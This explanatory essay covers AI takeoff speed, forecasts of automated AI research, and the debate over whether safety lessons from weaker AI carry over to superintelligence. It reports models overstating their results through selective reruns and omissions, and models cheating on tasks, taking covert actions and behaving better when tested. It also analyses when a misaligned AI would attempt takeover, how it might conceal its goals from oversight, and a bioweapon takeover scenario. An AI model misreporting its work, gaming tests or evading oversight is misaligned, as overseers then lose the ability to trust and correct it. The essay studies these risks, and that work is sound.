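GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent by a more generous count, but its method made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but barely mentioned the reruns in its final write-up. If people have to check everything an AI reports, it saves them less time.

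Newer models had probably read about the human method in their training data, but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, without citing its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. This was only one problem, and the percentages might be quite different for another invention.

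Other tests have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests exaggerate AI's research ability because they use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

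AI does better when people have already chosen the goal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI had Sol run the post-training of a smaller model after a short prompt, though an employee later qualified that account. Sol chose the training settings and chips and started the run. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

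AI models also show signs of progress beyond routine work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly just shortened the training schedule, while Claude Fable added new ideas.

Epoch's result and METR's are compatible, because AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research goes ten times as fast, but the AI would fail any test that required it to do the whole job. METR's result is about how much AI helps now, while Epoch's is better evidence about whether AI could take over the work people still do. Until it does, human researchers limit how far the loop can accelerate.

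### From a doubling to a date

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculates that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

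All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They used several methods:

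| What the forecasters extended or adjusted | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
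| Their full model, adjusted to match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods behind these dates rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would move together. The February date also becomes later when the forecasters add their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its timelines had hardly changed. METR's report was a good reason to make the dates earlier, but such a large shift in three months suggests that the forecasts could easily change again.

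Cotra notes that if a compounding acceleration simply continues, it leads to superintelligence within a year. Others expect much slower progress, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects a fairly modest acceleration. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

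The current evidence fits a real but limited acceleration better than a 2040 median, because AI is already doing a lot of the work that Erdil expects will take a long time to automate. But it doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. With r near 1, and with people still needed to choose ideas and check results, progress could stay at two or three times its old pace for years, which would still be fast enough to surprise most people.

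### Whether a large gap depends on the loop

As chess programs show, steady progress can produce a large gap between AI and human ability even if AI does not speed up AI research, provided there is enough room above human ability and developers keep improving their systems. Human abilities barely change while AI improves, so even slow progress can eventually put AI far ahead. Under these conditions, using AI to speed up the research only makes the gap appear sooner.

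The feedback loop could matter more if the other sources of progress run out. AI companies have been increasing their research staff about 2.3-fold a year. To keep that up, a company that started with 5,000 researchers would have to hire everyone on Earth within about 17 years. Once staff and computing power stop growing, each doubling of total research effort would take people working without AI's help twice as long as the one before. Even a loop too weak to cause an explosion could then carry AI well beyond the point where human effort alone would have stalled. With an r of 0.8, and a first doubling that took a year, ten doublings would take about 20 years instead of 1,023.

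AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips and helping to build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that these slower feedback loops could still lead to very rapid progress if the software loop stalls. They estimate that each could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. A weak software loop might therefore delay a decisive gap between AI and people by years without preventing it. The speed of the loop matters more for the gap between one developer and its rivals, because the rivals' AI is improving too.

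## Whether safety lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI

A large gap between AI and people would be most dangerous if the AI had goals its developers didn't intend. Engineers usually find and fix faults by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail at the point where it matters most, whether AI reaches that point suddenly or gradually. Most of their critics accept that such a point exists but expect developers to learn a lot before AI reaches it.

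### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a period before any AI could overpower humanity and a period after. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can safely test an AI, watch it fail and correct it only while it could not overpower them.
2. If AI keeps improving, some AI or group of AIs will eventually be able to overpower them.
3. Having that option may change what an AI does.
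4. So alignment has to hold, the first time, in conditions that nobody could test, however smoothly AI arrives at them.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country, and who first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople could throw him out. Similarly, an AI with no chance of seizing power gains nothing by trying, so it may behave well whether or not developers have aligned it.

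Passing such a test can be weak evidence that an AI is aligned. Suppose an aligned AI always passes, and a misaligned one passes 90 percent of the time because it would gain nothing by misbehaving. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who thought the AI was 50 percent likely to be aligned should raise that estimate to about 53 percent. Passing ten independent tests would raise it to about 74 percent, but the tests aren't independent if the AI passes them all for the same reason.

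None of the premises is about speed or sudden jumps. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, because their argument only requires AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They think a fast takeoff is decently likely and treat that as a reason to act early. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than everyone at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the Moon.

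This part of the argument is sound. Its premises establish that even gradual progress in AI will eventually put people in conditions they haven't tested, but they don't show that alignment will fail in those conditions. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody understands AI well enough to predict how it will behave there, a claim most of their critics dispute.

### One critical try and many earlier ones

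Collier's review argued that continuous progress gives humanity more than one attempt. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers notice so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still get only one attempt, since the number of attempts depends on the consequences of failure rather than on how unfamiliar the problem is.

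Harms agrees that a long, slow period of working with weaker AI would help, much as beating weak opponents in a video game prepares a player for a strong one. But an AI that tries to take over and fails was not strong enough to succeed, so people would learn something from it without gaining any experience of AI that is.

Collier answered in the comments that this assumes too much, because success also depends on the world an AI faces. On this view, no single level of intelligence is enough, and a misaligned superintelligence might still fail.

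If Collier is right, a wide band separates "before" from "after", and a takeover attempt within it might or might not work. Suppose six generations of AI all try to take over, and their chances of success are 1, 3, 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. People have about a 60 percent chance of surviving the first four attempts, so they would probably get several chances to learn. Their chance of surviving all six is about 2 percent unless they learn enough from the early attempts to change the later odds. People would therefore have time to learn, but they would still need to make AI safe before it became strong enough that a takeover attempt would almost certainly work.

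In a passage collected in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, William MacAskill quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first is that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and the second is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

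Separating these claims resolves much of the disagreement between Collier and Harms. Harms says that Yudkowsky regards present research as insufficient, not irrelevant. Collier says she would agree with a book arguing that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of death, but she objects to the claim that death is certain. Harms concedes that the book doesn't prove certainty. They still disagree about how far lessons from weaker AI apply to stronger AI, and neither has a way to measure that.

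They also argued about the book's fictional AI, Sable, which sets out to gain power after its developers leave it to think for 16 hours. Collier thinks the story depends on a radical discontinuity. She asked why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them. One commenter replied that Sable combines about three technical advances, and that OpenAI made about as many between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by adding tools, training on hard problems with checkable answers, and using data written by other AI.

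Collier's question is good, and the book's story doesn't answer it. Developers have coped with large steps in AI capability before and kept using many of their methods afterward. But no step so far has given an AI a realistic chance of overpowering everyone, so past success is evidence about large steps in general, not about a step that would give an AI that chance.

### Whether failures would grow in plain view

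Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook too "binary" in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Because AI's skills are uneven, he expects them to pass the human level at different times, with no single moment that divides before from after. He also complains that the book dwells on accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the crews that returned safely.

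Barak extends the story of Bob by supposing that in practice there would be many Bobs, each a little more able than the last. They would start as interns, become managers, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone gave them a country. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful throughout, hiding his intentions flawlessly while being flawless at nothing else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will be because it "had many shots and missed them all", since he expects bad tendencies to cause failures of growing size long before AI could kill everyone.

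Scott Alexander, who recommends the book to general readers, is puzzled by the same feature of the argument. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he writes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to imagine a single AI waking up and becoming frightening before anyone notices. He has argued with them about this and still doesn't understand why they expect it. Their premises require dangerous tendencies to stay hidden or uncorrected. A sudden awakening is the easiest way to imagine that, though they could answer that the premises don't require one.

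In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that failures will grow in step with ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to being a hominid doesn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. AI may show no clearly alarming behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous.

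That is a good objection to the view that damage is proportional to ability. Barak's claim requires only that weaker AI fail in some visible ways that resemble the later failures. An AI that could not destroy a tenth of the planet could still steal money or sabotage a company's research.

A commenter on Barak's post stated the disagreement more precisely. Let X be the level of ability above which a misaligned AI can reliably avoid detection, and Y the level at which AI could take over. If X is well below Y, researchers can study only the misaligned AIs below X, but their methods have to work at Y. Also, when researchers stop seeing bad behaviour in AIs just below X, they can't easily tell whether they have removed its cause or only made it harder to see. If X is above Y, researchers will probably catch misaligned AI before it can take over, much as Barak expects.

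It is unclear whether AI will be able to conceal a goal before it can conquer the world. Concealing a goal seems easier, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But a widely used AI would have to conceal its goal repeatedly. If it gave itself away in one conversation in a million, it would do so about 100 times in 100 million conversations, though someone would still have to recognise the evidence.

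Some engineered systems do fail all at once. Another commenter, on the page that quotes Alexander, gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because cold rubber seals let hot gas escape from a booster. The final failure was sudden, but engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Because of those warnings, the disaster fits Barak's description of missed shots at least as well.

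In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning sign doesn't help people who don't know what to do about it. Their example is the *Titan*, the submersible that imploded in 2023 on a dive to the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. Their point is a fair addition to Barak's view, because it is often much easier to see that a model misbehaves than to find out why.

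### When a misaligned AI would show itself

The clearest warning would be a failed attempt by an AI to seize power. Whether people should expect one depends on what a misaligned AI would gain by waiting.

Suppose an AI could try now, with a chance p₁ of success. If it waits, there is a chance q that its goals will survive, in itself or in a successor, until an attempt would succeed with chance p₂. If it cares only about succeeding eventually, it does better to act early only if

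p₁ > q × p₂

In the table, p₂ is 90 percent. The values in the last column hold if the AI acts as soon as its chance of success passes the level in the middle column.

| Chance that its goals survive (q) | It acts early only above this chance of success | Chance that such an attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 18% | 82% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

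An AI that expects its goals to last would wait until it was likely to win, so people would probably get no failed attempt to learn from. An AI that expected developers to replace it next month with something quite different would act despite terrible odds and almost certainly fail. Frequent retraining therefore makes an early warning more likely, provided it changes the AI's goals. If successors share those goals, q stays high however often developers replace the model. The commenter who proposed X and Y raised this possibility with Barak, who had doubted that one model would lie in wait on behalf of another several generations later.

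The same calculation can apply to a period of steady progress. Suppose an AI's chance of success starts at 1 percent and triples every year, and its goals have a 50 percent chance of surviving each year. Waiting a year multiplies its prospects by 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, so it waits. If the tripling took two years, waiting for it would multiply the AI's prospects by 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, so the AI would do better to try at once, even with a 99 percent chance of failure.

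Progress is perfectly smooth in both cases, but people get an early warning only in the slower one. So takeoff speed can affect the outcome, because it can determine whether people discover that an AI is misaligned while it is still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a failed attempt wouldn't teach anyone how to align the next AI. That may be true, but it would show people that their methods had failed, which they might not otherwise know.

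The calculation assumes that failing is no worse for the AI than never trying. An AI that valued its present existence, or could get some of what it wanted by cooperating, would have more reason to wait. One that overestimated its chances would act too soon. The calculation also assumes an AI that plans carefully over years, whereas the misbehaviour researchers see in today's models mostly looks like taking shortcuts on the task at hand.

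### Whether each generation can align the next

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, when AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he argues that people will first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align one at human level, then work with both to align the next, so they will have AI help when they align a superintelligence. He also expects them to know much more by then about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He thinks this period will last months or years, not the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered.

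The book spends a few pages rejecting the idea, and *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* argues that these pages should be the most controversial. According to that review, the book attributes two plans to AI companies. In the modest plan, AI only helps people understand whether another AI is aligned. In the ambitious one, AI does all the alignment work. In Barak's summary, the book answers that an AI is either too weak to help much or already too clever to trust.

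AI seems able to help a great deal with ordinary research without being completely trusted. At some companies, it already does most of the engineering while people choose the goals and check the results. Alignment research is harder to check. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, both overstated what they had achieved. Epoch could detect this by measuring the results, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether an AI is aligned.

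MacAskill's plan also depends on how risk changes with the size of a step. Suppose one leap to superintelligence would carry a 20 percent chance that alignment fails, and developers split it into ten small steps. If each step carries a tenth of the risk, or 2 percent, the chance of at least one failure is still about 18 percent. If each carries a hundredth, or 0.2 percent, that chance falls to about 2 percent. Small steps therefore help a lot only if risk falls much faster than step size.

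Safety lessons might well carry over through a chain of ten small steps in capability, since supervising a near equal is presumably much easier than supervising something far more able. People can also survive and correct failures in the early steps. But a mistake that everyone in the chain shares could pass through all ten steps. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* adds that the people at the top of the chain may not stay useful. In chess, a human working with a program now makes more mistakes than the program alone.

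Researchers have run small versions of this chain. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn well from a weak one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and asked how much of its own ability it showed:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

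The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. With a supervisor score of 60 and a ceiling of 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap with a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues also encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. But the stronger models typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which was the closest of the tests to real alignment work.

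The good results show that a student doesn't have to inherit all its supervisor's mistakes, but they may overstate how well the method would work on a superhuman AI. GPT-4 had already been trained on a huge amount of text in which people did such tasks well, and a superhuman AI might have no similar examples of superhuman work. The student also had no reason to mislead its supervisor, so the experiment tests whether weak supervision can bring out an ability, not whether it can control an AI that resists it.

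Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) came closer to the harder problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had weaker language models oversee stronger opponents in four games, including one in which the overseer had to find a deliberate flaw in computer code. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted model checked a stronger one, which then became the next trusted model. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, this chain would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three. The rates were lower against stronger opponents.

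These games are simple, and the overseers had few of the tools a company would use. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that a chain of small steps alone makes oversight reliable. They also vary so much between games that the choice of method seems to matter a lot.

Some evidence suggests that models also share mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues found that strong models gained more from weak supervisors when the two knew different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, later overseers will be more capable than earlier ones but also more likely to miss the tested AI's mistakes.

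### The world at the moment of the test

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different step. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't limited to those conditions. To justify it, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to claim either that superintelligence will arrive while the world still looks much as it does now, or that the changes before then won't help.

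Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that changes before superintelligence won't help, but say almost nothing in their book to support it. Superintelligence might be decades away, and before it arrives, powerful AI might be in use for a long time and researchers might gain far more experience of AI taking harmful actions that nobody intended. Barak adds that using AI makes people better at defending against attacks and at controlling AI. Lawfare similarly says Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would win.

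This objection was stronger when there seemed to be plenty of time before superintelligence. If forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the world will have changed less by then than Shlegeris imagined, which makes it more plausible that superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's. Shlegeris also sees substantial risk from AI that isn't wildly superintelligent and thinks people might hand over control voluntarily, so the critical moment could come earlier than the book suggests.

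An exchange between Shlegeris and Yudkowsky, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, raised the question of whether there are crucial problems that researchers wouldn't have found in weaker models, however hard they looked. The two would disagree on this even if progress were arbitrarily gradual. No weaker model has a real opportunity to take over, and such an opportunity may be hard to imitate convincingly. But the tendencies that would lead an AI to use one might show up in smaller ways that researchers can look for now.

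Better safeguards and more experience could keep pace with AI or fall behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the race with a simple difference:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

C(AI) is the ability of AI to cause serious consequences, and C(control) is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, restrict and interrupt it. By definition, G increases whenever AI's ability grows faster than control, but this doesn't prove that control has become inadequate.

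For example, suppose a common scale existed, with AI at 50 and gaining 10 points a year, and safeguards able to handle 70 and gaining 5. G is −20 and rises by 5 a year, so the safeguards remain adequate for four years. If AI were slowed or the safeguards improved within that time, AI might never exceed what the safeguards can handle. Now suppose AI is at 90 and safeguards are at 70, but the safeguards are catching up by 5 points a year. The situation would be unsafe for four years despite the encouraging trend.

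Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no such scale exists. They would assess each kind of failure separately, because a single score could hide a serious weakness in one safeguard behind improvements in others. The comparison also has to cover more than a model's own abilities, because the same model can be manageable with narrow permissions and dangerous when a company connects it to vital equipment. They add that developers may change their models faster than anyone can update the safeguards, but that this does no harm if the old safeguards already cover the change or if developers delay the release.

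Their framework helps clarify the argument from before and after. G can rise without any jumps, yet reaching the limit may still have sudden and irreversible consequences. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that smoothness doesn't remove the danger, but not the claim that people can't see the limit coming. Whether they can depends on how well they can measure both sides.

### What tests of current models show

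Collier thinks that developers have done reasonably well so far. They fixed the most notorious misbehaviour, such as the hostility of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, and many other problems came from commercial incentives rather than technical difficulty. A commenter replied that several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often cheated on programming tasks. The companies knew this before release but couldn't fix it in time. Collier thinks companies could solve the cheating if they made it a priority.

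Newer figures partly bear this out. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating a lot. One of the most capable models has the lowest rate, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. Google's two models show that one can infer little about a model from the company that made it.

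Even the lowest rate isn't very low for a system that people use constantly. If each run had an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, there would be a 55 percent chance of at least one case in 100 runs. One commenter on Barak's post had said that near-zero failure on tasks within a model's abilities would be a reason to think better of current methods. Only GPT-6.2 Astra is close to that standard. But even a perfect score would only cover ordinary tasks, where an AI has little to gain and nobody's survival depends on the result.

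Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train away a more worrying tendency in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI that Barak worked on. They taught o3 principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and had it reason about those principles before acting. In situations unlike those in its training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

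That is good evidence that a lesson can carry over to new situations. But the models also behaved better when they seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not hold outside tests. This is a mild version of the problem with Bob, and it appeared in a model that had no prospect of taking over. It also supports Barak's view, because researchers noticed the problem in a weak model and could start working on it.

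METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report is the most direct assessment of a whole company's safety case. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was to agree, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

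Limited ability is the only reason for thinking an AI safe that cannot carry over to stronger AI. A company that relies on its model's weakness has to find another reason before the weakness disappears, whereas one that relies on good alignment training could hope to reuse and improve it for the next model. METR's finding is therefore close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict for the period before AI becomes dangerous, but it covers one company at one time and doesn't show that a better reason can't be found.

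Christiano has become much more pessimistic, even though he thinks developers can learn from early failures. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gray Swan's figures show that many models do something like this on small tasks. They can't show whether the same habit would lead a much stronger AI to seize control, so Christiano's warning remains a judgement. He spent years arguing that progress would be gradual, but gradual progress doesn't reassure him if developers advance faster than they learn.

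## Rival developers, warning signs and time to respond

Gradual progress might protect people even if safety lessons from weaker AI don't carry over to stronger AI. A dangerous AI would exist alongside others almost as capable, and their owners could use them to resist it. Governments would also see warning signs and have time to act.

### Whether small steps keep rivals close

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarized the usual argument about rivals before arguing against it. On this view, large jumps in technology are very rare, and no single project is likely to invent more than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as the Industrial Revolution did, among many groups that trade with one another and steal one another's ideas. The leader would always have rivals only slightly behind, and they could unite against it.

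Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He based this on military history, in which, for example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. No country ever had a 30-year lead, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might give the same advantage as a 30-year lead.

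If research runs ten times faster than it used to, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the earlier pace, and at 100 times faster it equals 25 years. The leader could therefore be far ahead in technology without making a large jump.

Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep such a lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everything others published. AI might speed up research enormously, but leaks and spying would still depend largely on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

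Even a 30-year lead may not give lasting control. The United States had at least that large a technological lead over the Taliban but still failed to keep them out of power in Afghanistan. Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader's three-month lead would stay three months long and become more valuable as research sped up. In reality, a leading project might get 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between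 them grows only slightly while their speed rises a lot, so the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

For example, a leader might have 30 ideas that its rival lacks, while the rival gains ten ideas a month. The lead is three months. If public research then makes everyone ten times faster and the leader's advantage stays at 30 ideas, the rival can catch up in nine days. Those nine days are still worth three months of progress at the earlier pace. A lead that stayed at three months would be worth 30 months of progress at that pace, but this requires the leader to make most of its progress by itself.

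Kokotajlo concluded that when many groups contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them gaining a decisive advantage. He didn't rule it out, though, and thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, taking over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but was more doubtful about companies.

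The revised argument depends on how much of the speed-up stays private. If companies keep their best models for their own research, as Anthropic did for months with the model behind the Riemann proof, the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy weakens and leads last longer. This can happen even when progress is smooth and each private model is only a little better than the last.

### When a small advantage is enough

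An AI might not need to be far ahead in general to gain a decisive advantage. Kaj Sotala's 2016 essay *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that it needs only some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it. In Sotala's example, an AI becomes slightly too good at biological warfare for people to stop it. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure. This requires only moderate skill at production and logistics, and no intelligence explosion.

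Attackers often have an advantage because defenders have to stop every attempt. But an AI that relied on power stations run by people would harm itself by killing those people, so it would first need some way to rebuild. An attack might also take more ability if the AI cared about the happiness of people now alive, because it would have to find a less destructive method.

Sotala's argument fits what we know about AI's uneven skills, but it gives us less reason to hope that close rivals will protect people. If ten companies have AI of similar ability, none can easily dominate the others. But if attack is easier than defence, there are ten possible sources of an attack instead of one. Close rivals help much more if their AI can block an attack than if it can only retaliate.

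### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how closely others follow the leading companies. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

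If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lag means that the leader's models can finish tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. With a lag of six and a half months, the ratio is about 3.5. The true gaps are probably larger, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

A follower's lag is also not the time it would take to catch a leader that stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn. If u is the ratio of learned progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops, then, with steady research,

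catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader needs about twice its original lag to catch up once the leader stops. If it gets only 20 percent from the leader, it needs about 1.1 times the lag. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a stopped leader. These figures are illustrative and don't measure any real country, but they are a reason to think a leading company could pause for longer than its lead before being caught.

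The lag also gives defenders some time. OpenAI expects open models to get closer to today's frontier, and its president, Greg Brockman, has described a "defenders window" in which only a few companies have the strongest AI. If attackers get comparable AI six or seven months later, defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Many organisations take longer to replace old software.

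### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no one has a decisive advantage in a conflict and no AI ever tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the fact that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests, even if voting and property laws stay the same.

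A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work. Those companies can use their profits to lobby for looser rules, which lead to more automation and less need for workers. AI that writes most of the news and entertainment could also make people more willing to accept the change. Each company or government might have good reasons for its decisions, and those that refused to use AI could lose out to competitors. If the share of necessary work done by people fell by 10 percent a year, it would halve in less than seven years, though no single year would stand out.

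Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. Rulers with large oil revenues often depend less on taxpayers and are less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners in many countries also have great political influence, although they don't work. So people can keep power after others stop needing their labour, at least while elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest as a warning that elections would have to do much more to protect people's power than they do now.

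Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is even slower for uses where mistakes could kill someone.

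Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A company decides which accounts, equipment and decisions to give an AI, and will normally want evidence that it works in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. People can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and build systems that fail safely. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they favour making society more resilient over trying to stop dangerous AI from existing.

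Their view has some support among AI developers. OpenAI described it as one of two schools of thought about AI, the other being concerned with superintelligence. OpenAI also argued that AI about as capable as the systems of that time should face few new rules.

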